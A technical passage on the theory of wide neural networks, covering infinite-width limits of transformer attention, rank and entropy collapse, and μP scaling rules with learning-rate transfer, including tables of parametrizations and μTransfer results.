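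$$p_{ij}=\frac{q^i\cdot k^j}{\sqrt n}$$

measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{s}e^{p_{im}}},\qquad y^i=\sum_{j=1}^{s}a_{ij}v^j .$$

One set of these matrices is called a head. Most transformers run several heads in parallel, multiply each head's output by another matrix, and add the results.

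The sequence length $s$ stays fixed as the width grows, so a head has only $s^2$ scores regardless of its width. If those scores are random, averaging over neurons does not remove their randomness.

### Dividing by the width or by its square root

The queries and keys come from different random matrices at initialisation, so the products $q^i_\alpha k^j_\alpha$ have mean zero. If each has variance 1, their sum over $n$ coordinates has standard deviation $\sqrt n$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ gives a score that is approximately standard Gaussian at any large width, by the central limit theorem. Dividing by $n$ instead gives a score that tends to zero, by the law of large numbers. The standard deviation of this second score is about 0.06 at width 256 and 0.016 at width 4,096.

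Yang needs the attention scores to converge to constants because the NETSOR+ theorem covers only parameters with fixed limits. Dividing the scores by $n$ ensures this. The attention weights then also converge to constants, so in the limit the layer is a fixed combination of value vectors, and the Gaussian limit follows as for any other architecture.

With independent query and key matrices, however, the constant is zero and every weight tends to $1/s$. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Infinite attention* that the layer then gives the same output at every position, like global average pooling. They propose starting with $W_Q=W_K$, so that the score between two positions tends to the covariance of their activations. If two positions are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, each has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so 73% of its weight is on itself.

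Even so, fixed weights restrict which kernels the limit can produce. The kernel of a convolution with filter width 3 compares the left neighbour of one position with the left neighbour of another, and the right with the right, but never left with right. With fixed attention weights, the kernel contains the product $a_{ij}a_{i'j'}$ for every pair of positions $j$ and $j'$, so a layer that attends to both neighbours also compares left with right. Random weights avoid this because each head can attend to a single random offset, the same at every position. Hron and colleagues prove that no fixed weights reproduce the convolutional kernel for all inputs, while a suitable distribution of random scores does.

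### A Gaussian limit from infinitely many heads

For this reason they return to $\sqrt n$. Write $\kappa(i,j)$ for the limiting covariance between the activations at positions $i$ and $j$. The scores of one head are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{ij}\,p_{i'j'}]=\kappa(i,i')\,\kappa(j,j'),$$

when all weight matrices have variance $1/n$. The first factor comes from the queries and the second from the keys. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula as a starting point.

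All $n$ coordinates of a head's output share the same random weights $a_{ij}$, so they stay dependent at any width. This defeats both the exchangeability argument of Matthews and colleagues, which needs the coordinates to behave in the limit as if they were independent, and Gaussian conditioning, which needs their covariance to settle to a fixed value. Different heads, however, have independent scores. If $H$ heads each contribute a term of size $1/\sqrt H$, the central limit theorem applies to the sum over heads, and as $n$ and $H$ both grow the output becomes Gaussian with covariance

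$$K(i,i')=\sum_{j,j'}\kappa(j,j')\;\mathbb{E}[a_{ij}\,a_{i'j'}].$$

In a simulation at width 1,000, the output of a single head was clearly not Gaussian, while that of 100 heads was.

The remaining expectation has no closed form for softmax, so Hron and colleagues replaced softmax with the identity, which gives $K(i,i')=\kappa(i,i')\sum_{j,j'}\kappa(j,j')^2$. This kernel is easy to compute, but it is only the input covariance multiplied by a single number, which layer normalisation removes. To get a useful kernel, they had to add a skip connection or positional encodings, which mark each position's place in the sequence. Their best attention NNGP reached 80.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.9% for global average pooling and 80.4% for local average pooling.

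### Finitely many heads

The original transformer had 8 heads with queries and keys of length 64, and GPT-3 had 96 heads with queries and keys of length 128. Sakai and colleagues therefore fix the number of heads, keep the division by $\sqrt n$, and study the layer's infinite-width limit.

Their proof has two steps. They first show that the scores converge jointly to Gaussian variables with the covariance given above. These variables are independent of the limit variables $Z$ of all the vectors in the program, because one coordinate contributes only about $1/\sqrt n$ to a score and so reveals almost nothing about it. They then treat the scores as given and apply the ordinary master theorem to everything else. For any bounded, sufficiently smooth function $\psi$, the average over the coordinates of an output vector satisfies

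$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}\psi(y_\alpha)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(Z^{y})\,\big|\,\text{scores}\big]$$

in distribution. The master theorem has a fixed number on the right-hand side. Here the right-hand side is random, since it depends on the scores.

An example with one head and two positions shows what this does to the output. Let the activations at the two positions be uncorrelated with mean square 1, and let every weight matrix have variance $1/n$. The scores $p_{11}$ and $p_{12}$ are then independent standard Gaussians, and the first position puts weight

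$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{11}-p_{12})}}$$

on its own value. A coordinate of its output is $y=av_1+(1-a)v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. Once we know $a$, the output is Gaussian with variance $a^2+(1-a)^2$:

| Difference between the scores | Weights | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.79 |
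| 4 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.96 |

When the scores are close, the layer averages two independent numbers and the result is small. When they are far apart, it passes on one value almost unchanged. The output is therefore a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, and the wide ones supply most of the extreme values. For the same two positions, the three theories predict:

| Scores divided by | Heads | Variance of the output | Values beyond 4 standard deviations |
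|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Any number | 0.50 | 1 in 16,000 |
| $\sqrt n$ | Infinitely many | 0.64 | 1 in 16,000 |
| $\sqrt n$ | One | 0.64 | 1 in 6,600 |

In this example, a single coordinate has only slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. With one head, its fourth moment is 4% above that of a Gaussian with the same variance, and with eight heads the excess falls to 0.5%. The dependence between coordinates matters more. With one head, the mean square of the whole output vector equals $a^2+(1-a)^2$ in the limit, so it varies by about 20% from one random network to the next, however wide the networks are. With eight heads it still varies by about 7%.

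Sakai and colleagues tested the limit on sequences of four positions with uncorrelated activations. With two heads, they compared the simulated output with the predicted distribution at widths 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, and the gap shrank steadily as the width grew. At width 256, scores divided by $n$ clustered around zero, while scores divided by $\sqrt n$ kept their predicted spread, and the prediction also held for 1 head and for 256 heads. They also gave each head queries and keys of length 64, as practitioners do, and increased the width from 64 to 1,024 while increasing the number of heads from 1 to 16. The simulated distributions stayed close to the predicted ones, although the theorem assumes square $n\times n$ matrices.

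### Counterexample or extension

A one-head attention layer with the usual scaling is not a Gaussian process. This 2025 result is consistent with the theorem in Yang's first tensor-programs paper, because the theorem's condition on parameters excludes random scores. Yang's appendix mentions the usual division by $\sqrt n$ but chooses $n$ instead. The result does contradict a literal reading of the paper's full title, which states that wide networks "of Any Architecture are Gaussian Processes".

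This theorem extends the general approach, since its proof also relies on the master theorem at its central step and its result keeps the rules for limit variables and adds one for scores. But it lacks the property that makes tensor programs useful, which is that each line can use the results of earlier ones. It requires the attention layer's inputs to come from an ordinary NETSOR program. The layer's output does not qualify because averages over its coordinates stay random, so the theorem does not cover a second attention layer that takes this output as its input.

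The general theory currently covers the usual form of attention one layer at a time and only at initialisation. An obvious way to extend it to several layers is to hold the scores of all layers fixed, apply the usual rules, and average over the scores at the end. Nobody has proved that this procedure works when the variances of the second layer's scores depend on the first layer's scores. Sakai and colleagues describe deeper networks as still challenging and training as even harder.

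### The error bound for scores divided by the width

The theory covers whole networks when scores are divided by $n$, and since 2026 it has included the error bound of Agazzi and colleagues. NETSOR$^K$, their restricted version of NETSOR+, can express layer normalisation, scores, softmax and the weighted sum of values. The weighted sum multiplies weights by values, so its slope is unbounded, but it grows slowly enough for the proof.

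The length of the queries and keys is one of the hidden widths in the bound, and a length of 64 contributes $1/\sqrt{64}=0.125$. When the query and key matrices are independent, a score divided by 64 also has a standard deviation of 0.125. The error that the theorem bounds therefore includes the layer's entire comparison between positions. Agazzi and colleagues note that dividing the score by the square root of the length instead would require a central limit theorem with an error bound, which their proof does not contain.

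Stacked attention layers without skip connections violate the assumption that no pre-activation vector becomes a linear combination of the others. The first layer gives every position the same output in the limit, so the next layer receives $s$ identical vectors.

### Rank collapse

The same loss of distinctions occurs in deep transformers of ordinary width. In 2021 Dong and colleagues proved that, without skip connections, the vectors at different positions converge to one another extremely fast as depth increases. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of these vectors approaches rank one.

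*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) showed how this prevents training. If all positions have the same value vector, any weighted average of the values is that vector. Changing the queries or keys then has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero and the network cannot learn where to attend.

Skip connections slow the collapse but may not prevent it. To calculate how fast it proceeds, Noci and colleagues assume that every attention weight is exactly $1/s$. They prove that this holds under their initialisation as the queries and keys grow longer, and simulations at length 512 stayed close to their formulas. Each layer then adds a random multiple of the average vector to every position:

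$$x^i\;\leftarrow\;x^i+\alpha\,W_V\bar x .$$

This multiplies the squared length of the average $\bar x$ by $1+\alpha^2$ and leaves the differences between positions as they were. If $s$ perpendicular vectors of equal length enter the network, their correlation after $L$ layers is

$$\frac{(1+\alpha^2)^L-1}{(1+\alpha^2)^L+s-1}.$$

For ten positions and $\alpha=1$, the correlation is 0.76 after 5 layers and 0.998 after 12. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt L$, the factor $(1+\alpha^2)^L$ never exceeds $e$, so the correlation stays below 0.15 at any depth. This is the scaling under which the width and depth limits commute in ordinary residual networks.

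Noci and colleagues also found that doubling the squared norm of the sequence's activations doubles the squared gradient norm for the value matrix but multiplies it by eight for the query matrix. No single learning rate suits both, which may be why transformers usually need an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each gradient.

Assuming uniform weights leaves out the randomness of the scores, which later work has tried to restore. *Mind the Gap* (2024) lets the sequence length $T$ grow in proportion to the width. A random attention matrix then preserves one direction, the average over positions, and multiplies all the others by about $1/\sqrt T$. With 1,024 positions, a single layer shrinks the differences between positions to about 1/32 of their size. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds that dropout keeps the correlation below 1, as it does in deep fully connected networks.

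If the scores are too large, each position instead puts nearly all its weight on one other position, which is called entropy collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates where rank collapse and entropy collapse occur for a 60-layer version of the language model BERT, and finds a trainable region between them. Networks that started in either kind of collapse failed to train, as the theory predicted. These regions resemble the diagram of order and chaos for fully connected networks. Dividing by $n$ makes the attention weights uniform, which puts the network in the rank collapse region unless its skip connections are strong enough.

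### Why training may call for the other divisor

Dividing scores by the square root of the query and key length $n_k$ seems best only at initialisation, because during training the gradient of a score with respect to a key points along the query. Suppose a few gradient steps add $0.1\,q$ to a key. The inner product $q\cdot k$ then grows by $0.1\lVert q\rVert^2$, or about $0.1\,n_k$. Divided by $\sqrt{n_k}$, this change is 0.8 at length 64 and 6.4 at length 4,096, while divided by $n_k$ it is 0.1 at both. Yang had already noted that scores divided by the square root blow up once the products $q_\alpha k_\alpha$ no longer average to zero, and μP divides by $n_k$ for the same reason.

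In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) find this argument incomplete, because one can keep the square root if the updates move each coordinate of a key by only about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. In their experiments with vision transformers, good learning rates carried over from short keys to long ones about equally well under either rule. But they prove that only division by $n_k$ gives stochastic gradient descent a stable limit as $n_k$ grows. Otherwise, the gradients in the backward pass diverge after two or more steps unless the initial query and key weights are small enough.

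In that limit, every head starts with scores of zero and follows the same equations, so all heads learn the same attention pattern and the layer behaves as if it had one head. The variance of the scores across heads, measured after 2,500 training steps, fell as $1/n_k^2$ when the scores were divided by $n_k$, but did not fall with $n_k$ when they were divided by $\sqrt{n_k}$. Some tasks may need several patterns, so increasing $n_k$ could add computation without improving performance.

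Bordelon and colleagues therefore also fix $n_k$ and let the number of heads grow. Each head is then a random draw from a distribution that evolves during training, while the network's outputs follow a deterministic path. This limit extends Hron and colleagues' description of initialisation to training, except that the activations generally stop being Gaussian. It is also closer to how large models are scaled, since the number of heads tends to grow faster than the key length. When depth grows as well, Bordelon and colleagues find that keeping the random initial layers influential conflicts with letting the weights inside each block learn.

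In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) take the number of heads and the number of layers to infinity and describe each layer by a probability distribution over head parameters. They prove that training reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and the attention layer's NTK meets a non-degeneracy condition. The result applies only to a simplified transformer with the key matrix fixed to the identity and no fully connected layers.

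### When query heads share keys and values

Many current language models use grouped-query attention to save memory. In this design, $r$ query heads share one key head and one value head. In Llama 3 8B, $r$ is 4. The key and value matrices then have $n/r$ rows instead of $n$, and the network uses each row $r$ times.

Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, work out how this changes the learning rate. They measure a matrix by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. With weight variance $1/n$, the initial key matrix has norm of about $1+1/\sqrt r$. Adam changes every entry by about the learning rate $\eta$, which gives an update of norm up to $\eta n/\sqrt r$. For the update to have the same relative size at every $r$, the learning rate must be proportional to

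$$\eta\propto\frac{1+\sqrt r}{2n}.$$

Compared with ordinary attention, this raises the rate for keys and values by a factor of 1.5 at $r=4$ and 2.2 at $r=12$.

The usual test of a μP implementation is to check that activations change by similar amounts at every model size. Ordinary μP passed this test with grouped queries, yet the best learning rate still shifted when the number of key heads changed. Checking the norms of the weight updates revealed the problem. The corrected rule brought the best learning rates much closer together, but the results became noisier as the number of key heads fell. Chickering and colleagues suggest avoiding grouped queries where reliable transfer is essential.

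A width limit cannot determine this correction, because the factor $(1+\sqrt r)/2$ is constant for any fixed $r$, and a learning rate proportional to $1/n$ is already correct as $n$ grows. Chickering and colleagues acknowledge that $r$ rarely exceeds 16 in practice and that they aim to stop the best learning rate from drifting between real models.

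## Training that changes the features, and the scaling rules it gives

The learning-rate rule for grouped queries is a correction to μP, which sets how initial weights and learning rates depend on width so that training still changes the hidden layers as the network grows.

### Why a fixed kernel learns no features

As the derivation of the NTK showed, a gradient step in the NTK parametrization moves each hidden activation by only about $1/\sqrt n$. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work out what this means for a network's features, the activations $h_t(x)$ of its last hidden layer after $t$ training steps. They compare inputs through the feature kernel

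$$F_t(x,x')=\frac{h_t(x)\cdot h_t(x')}{n}.$$

Changes of size $1/\sqrt n$ in the activations alter this average by only about $1/\sqrt n$, so in the limit $F_t$ equals $F_0$ at every fixed step.

In a common form of pretraining, one trains a network on a large data set, discards its output layer, and fits a new linear layer to the features for another task. The fit depends on the features only through $F_t$, which does not change during training in the NTK limit, so a pretrained network does no better than a random one. Yang and Hu prove that the same holds when one fine-tunes the whole network. They illustrate this with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. In the NTK limit the vectors for American cities and states look random, while in a limit with feature learning the cities separate from the states. Finite networks with ordinary settings do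 learn features, but under the NTK parametrization feature learning fades as the width grows.

### abc-parametrizations and the Dynamical Dichotomy

To find out which other limits exist, Yang and Hu consider every rule that scales weights and learning rates by powers of the width. An abc-parametrization of a fully connected network sets

$$W^\ell=n^{-a_\ell}\,w^\ell,\qquad w^\ell_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\,n^{-2b_\ell}),\qquad \text{learning rate}=\eta\,n^{-c},$$

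and trains the $w^\ell$. The sum $a_\ell+b_\ell$ fixes the initial size of $W^\ell$. The exponent $a_\ell$ also sets how fast $W^\ell$ moves, because the multiplier enters once in the gradient and once more when the new $w^\ell$ is turned back into $W^\ell$. The effective learning rate of layer $\ell$ is therefore $\eta\,n^{-c-2a_\ell}$. Adding a number $\theta$ to every $a_\ell$ and subtracting $\theta$ from every $b_\ell$ and $2\theta$ from $c$ changes nothing in the network's training.

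| Parametrization | $a$ for input, hidden, output weights | $b$ for the same weights | $c$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with learning rate $\eta/n$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ |
| NTK | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ |
| μP | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes the features, which change by about $n^{-r}$ during training. Yang and Hu give a formula for $r$ in terms of the other exponents. They call a parametrization unstable if activations or outputs grow without bound as the width increases, and trivial if the output doesn't change during training in the infinite-width limit.

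Yang and Hu's Dynamical Dichotomy theorem divides all stable, nontrivial abc-parametrizations into two classes that do not overlap. If $r=0$, the features change in the limit. If $r>0$, they do not, and the function follows the same training equation as in the NTK limit, with some fixed kernel. The definitions alone do not rule out an overlap, since a linear network with one hidden layer both changes its features and follows a fixed-kernel equation if only its first layer trains. Yang and Hu exclude such cases by assuming that the activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU. They prove the theorem for fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

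The dichotomy rules out some limits one might expect. For example, no abc-parametrization leads to a function that follows the NTK equation plus a higher-order correction. In a feature-learning limit, the output must start at zero for every input and then follows a deterministic path, so there is no Gaussian process over functions to serve as a Bayesian prior.

Standard parametrization, the default in common software, is unstable with a constant learning rate as the width $n$ grows. The rate has to shrink like $1/n$, and the network is then in the kernel regime.

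### Deriving μP for a small network

A linear network with two hidden layers is enough to find the exponents:

$$h=Ux,\qquad \bar h=Wh,\qquad f=v\cdot\bar h .$$

The input $x$ has a fixed number $d$ of coordinates of typical size 1. The entries of $U$ have variance $1/d$ and those of $W$ have variance $1/n$, so the coordinates of $h$ and $\bar h$ are of order 1. Take one gradient step on $W$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$. The step adds $-\eta e\,vh^\top$ to $W$, so

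$$\Delta\bar h=-\eta e\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,v\approx-\eta e\,n\,v,\qquad \Delta f=v\cdot\Delta\bar h\approx-\eta e\,n\,\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

With standard output weights of size $1/\sqrt n$, $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is about 1 and the output changes by about $\eta n$. The learning rate $\eta$ must therefore be proportional to $1/n$ to keep the output change finite as $n$ grows. The features $\bar h$ then change by only $1/\sqrt n$, or about 1% at width 10,000.

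If the output weights have size $1/n$ instead, $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is about $1/n$, and both the output and each coordinate of $\bar h$ change by about $\eta$. The learning rate can therefore stay constant as the width grows, and the features still change.

The other two layers need their own learning rates. The gradient for $v$ is $\bar h$, so a step on $v$ changes the output by the learning rate times $\lVert\bar h\rVert^2\approx n$. The rate for $v$ must therefore be proportional to $1/n$. The gradient for $U$ is $(W^\top v)x^\top$, and $W^\top v$ has entries of size $1/n$, so the rate for $U$ must be proportional to $n$.

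Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. In a neuron with $n$ inputs, the effects of these changes add up in the same direction, so the learning rate must be proportional to $1/n$. Neurons in the first layer don't need this correction because the size of the network's input is fixed.

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
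|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1/d$ | $\eta n$ | $\eta$ |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $\eta/n$ | $\eta/n$ |

The first two numerical columns match the μP exponents in the earlier table. Yang and Hu prove that, up to the shift by $\theta$, μP is the only stable abc-parametrization that meets two conditions. The updates to every layer must have the largest effect that does not blow up, and the initial output weights must carry changes in the features through to the output. With one hidden layer, μP coincides with the mean-field parametrization, which several groups had already studied.

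### A whole training run as one program

Yang and Hu write the whole training run as one tensor program, as in the proof that the NTK stays fixed. This is possible because each update to a hidden matrix comes from just two vectors. Write $g_s=n\,\partial f/\partial(Wh)$ for the scaled gradient at step $s$, $h_s$ for the activations that $W$ multiplied at that step, and $e_s$ for the loss derivative. Then

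$$W_t h=W_0h-\eta\sum_{s<t}e_s\,\frac{h_s\cdot h}{n}\,g_s .$$

The right-hand side contains only the initial matrix, earlier vectors and averages over coordinates, all of which the language with averages allows. So the master theorem gives the outputs after any fixed number of training steps.

From the second forward pass on, $h$ depends on $W_0^\top g_0$, because the first update to the input weights used that product. The rule for transposes therefore adds a multiple of $g_0$ to the Gaussian part of $W_0h$. The pre-activations are generally no longer Gaussian, so a covariance matrix doesn't fully describe them.

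In one case the limit reduces to two numbers. Let

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_iw_i\,x,$$

where all $v_i$ and $w_i$ start as standard Gaussians, and train on the input 1 with target 1 and half the squared error as the loss. Under μP, each step adds $\eta(1-f)v_i$ to $w_i$ and $\eta(1-f)w_i$ to $v_i$. At any later time $w_i$ is $p$ times its own initial value plus $q$ times the initial value of $v_i$, and the reverse holds for $v_i$. By the law of large numbers the output on the training input is $2pq$ and the NTK, with μP's learning rates included, is $2(p^2+q^2)$.

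Training starts at $p=1$ and $q=0$, where the kernel is 2. With small steps, $p^2-q^2$ stays at 1, and training ends when $2pq=1$. This gives $p\approx1.10$ and $q\approx0.46$, so every neuron's weights have changed appreciably. The kernel has risen to 2.83, whereas a fixed-kernel calculation would have left it at 2.

Nonlinear networks are much harder because each training step composes the activation function and its derivative with the expressions from earlier steps. Even with a polynomial activation, one must take the expectation of a polynomial whose degree grows at least like $2^t$ with the number of steps $t$, which is about a million after 20 steps. For deeper networks, one must also compute the covariance of each new vector with all the earlier ones.

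Yang and Hu therefore compared the limit with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 for only a few training steps, using linear and quadratic activations, and found that they agreed. For real tasks, they used networks with one linear hidden layer. On Word2Vec and on Omniglot, a test of learning handwritten characters from a few examples, the infinitely wide μP network beat both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider.

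### What Adam adds to the language

The formula for $W_th$ requires every update to be a sum of products $g_ih_j$. Adam breaks this pattern because its first step essentially replaces each gradient entry by its sign. For a batch of examples, the entry is a sum $\sum_k g_i^kh_j^k$, and the sign of this sum does not split into a factor for $i$ and a factor for $j$.

Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, add the missing operation, a nonlinear outer product. From vectors $x$ and $y$ it builds the matrix with entries $\psi(x_i,y_j)$. Multiplying a vector $z$ by this matrix and dividing by $n$ gives

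$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\psi(x_i,y_j)\,z_j\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\big[\psi(x_i,Z^y)\,Z^z\big],$$

where the expectation holds $x_i$ fixed and averages over $Z^y$ and $Z^z$. The result is again a coordinatewise function of $x$, so the program can continue. They call the enlarged language NE⊗OR⊤ and prove its master theorem for Gaussian and non-Gaussian matrices.

The theorem applies to any optimiser that processes each weight's gradients separately, including Adam and plain gradient descent. The dichotomy between feature learning and kernel behaviour still holds. In the kernel regime, the change in the function still depends only on the function and the data, but it is no longer linear in the loss derivatives. Yang and Littwin derive the μP and NTK-type limits for every architecture the language can express, whereas Yang and Hu had derived the μP limit only for fully connected networks.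 The number of training steps is still fixed as the width grows.

### Learning rates that carry over from small models

μP became popular because of something these theorems do not prove. If training at width 256 and width 8,192 follows nearly the same limit, the best learning rate might be nearly the same too. One could then tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this procedure under the name μTransfer. With standard parametrization, the best learning rate for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 shifted by about a factor of ten between those two widths. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. The larger tests used transformers:

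| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Same as tuning the large model directly | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00, tuned directly |
| English–German translation, 211 million | 15 million | Same as tuning the large model directly | BLEU 26.34 | Training diverged, tuned directly |
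| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one full training run of BERT-large | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731, published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of the full training run | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. The scores here are medians over repeated searches. For the two translation models and BERT, copying settings between model sizes under standard parametrization made training diverge.

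The GPT-3 row has the largest scale but is the weakest comparison, because part of the gain may come from other differences between the models. The retrained baseline mistakenly used a different position encoding, and it used 16-bit arithmetic while the μP model used 32-bit. The μP model also did worse, at 74.7% against 77.1%, on one of the reported tests, which was to predict the last word of a passage after seeing several examples. The translation and BERT results are better evidence that μP itself makes the transfer work.

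*Tensor Programs V* lists dropout and weight decay among the settings that do not transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on both model size and data size. In its experiments on language models, transfer generally needed a small model with a width of at least about 256, trained for at least about 5,000 steps.

### What has been proved about transfer

The master theorem gives the limiting loss after a fixed number of steps for any learning rate. For the best learning rate to converge as well, the whole curve of loss against learning rate has to converge, and its lowest point must not jump or drift toward a learning rate of zero.

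*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves learning rate transfer for deep linear networks trained with squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, where the $L$ hidden matrices are trained and the input and output weights are fixed. After one step, the output is a polynomial in $\eta$. Under μP, the coefficient of $\eta^k$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so only the linear term remains in the limit. For a single example with target $y$ and input coordinates of mean square 1, the output tends to $\eta Ly$, which equals the target when $\eta=1/L$. For a general data set, the best rate under μP also tends to a positive constant, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, while under standard parametrization it tends to zero.

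At later steps the higher powers of $\eta$ no longer vanish. Hayou uses the master theorem to show that all the coefficients converge, but has to assume that the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. The proof does not cover nonlinear networks or Adam, though the best rate was also stable in experiments with ReLU networks trained by Adam for up to 100 steps.

Even a general proof of convergence would not explain why, as *Tensor Programs V* describes, the best learning rate settles at a width where the loss is still improving. Transfer is useful only when this happens, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the larger model. With one set of hyperparameters, four-layer transformers of widths from 256 to 32,768 performed better the wider they were, at nearly every point in training. Hayou's bound of $1/\sqrt n$ is no faster than the usual rate at which wide networks approach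 their limits, so it does not explain why the best learning rate should settle first.

The curvature of the loss, or sharpness, limits how large a stable gradient step can be. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found in 2024 that μP keeps sharpness consistent across widths, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

### Long runs and weight decay

Practical training runs are far longer than the ones these proofs cover, and they usually include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, multiplies weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. Under μP, a hidden matrix in a model 16 times as wide has 1/16 the learning rate, so its weights also decay at 1/16 the rate. "Independent" weight decay multiplies by $1-\lambda$ instead,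 so the decay rate doesn't change with width.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports pretraining LLaMA-type models of up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay, poorly with the usual kind, and somewhere in between with none. The paper concludes that, over a long run, independent weight decay is responsible for much of the stability of feature learning across widths that is usually credited to μP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several findings that μTransfer works mainly early in training unless one adjusts the weight decay.

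This is consistent with the theorems, which describe a fixed number of steps as width grows, but it weakens the argument that transfer in large language models follows from the μP limit alone.

The architecture can also keep the best learning rate from transferring between model sizes. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found this problem in nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weight and activation vectors at unit length. It also found that a new parametrization, νGPT, gave almost perfect transfer with no loss of performance.

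### The same limit from statistical physics

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derive the feature-learning limit with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), the method that Sompolinsky and colleagues had used for random recurrent networks. They start from the NTK parametrization, divide the output by $\gamma_0\sqrt n$ and raise the learning rate to compensate. The constant $\gamma_0$ controls the strength of feature learning. In the limit $\gamma_0 \to 0$ the kernel stays fixed, and at $\gamma_0=1$ the features evolve as they do under μP.

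The derivation considers the products of the initial weights with all the activations and gradients that occur during training, and integrates over the Gaussian weights. What is left depends on averages over neurons, chiefly

$$\Phi^\ell(t,s)=\frac1n\,\varphi\big(u^\ell(t)\big)\cdot\varphi\big(u^\ell(s)\big),\qquad G^\ell(t,s)=\frac1n\,g^\ell(t)\cdot g^\ell(s),$$

for every pair of times. As in the field theory of Segadlo and colleagues, a single value of each average dominates at large $n$. With one training example, a typical neuron then follows

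$$u^\ell(t)=\hat u^\ell(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\big[A^{\ell-1}(t,s)+\Delta(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}(t,s)\big]\,g^\ell(s)\,ds .$$

Here $\hat u^\ell$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Phi^{\ell-1}$, and $\Delta$ is minus the derivative of the loss. The equation has the same kinds of terms as the tensor program. The term $\hat u^\ell$ is the Gaussian part of a matrix product, the term with $A$ is the correction for transposes, and the term with $\Phi$ collects the weight updates.

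The averages and the behavior of the neurons depend on each other, so Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the averages, simulate many sample neurons, compute new averages from them and repeat until the averages stop changing. This takes polynomial time instead of the exponential time the exact calculation takes, but it introduces sampling error. In their experiments, the solutions predicted the training of wide networks in settings where a fixed NTK, the gradient independence assumption and a first-order correction to the NTK each failed.

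The argument is less rigorous than the master theorem because it assumes that the dominant value of the integral gives the correct limit. But its discrete-time version at $\gamma_0=1$ recovers exactly the process that Yang and Hu derived from tensor programs. DMFT is also more practical than tensor programs for computing the limit of a nonlinear network over many steps.

### The same rules from matrix norms

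A user who wants only the scaling rules can avoid infinite-width limits altogether. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derive μP from the spectral norms of the weight matrices and their updates. For a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, they require

$$\lVert W\rVert\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert\Delta W\rVert\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}} .$$

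A vector with $n_{\text{in}}$ coordinates of order 1 has length about $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$. Multiplying it by a matrix that satisfies the condition gives a vector of length at most about $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$, so the new coordinates are also at most of order 1. The same bound applies to the change in the features.

These are upper limits, and feature learning also requires that the changes not be much smaller. For one step on one example, the update is the product of a gradient vector and the layer's input, so the update multiplies the length of that input by exactly its own spectral norm. This alignment makes updates far more effective than random matrices with entries of the same size. At width 10,000, an aligned update of norm 1 has entries of around 0.0001, compared with around 0.005 for a random matrix of norm about 1.

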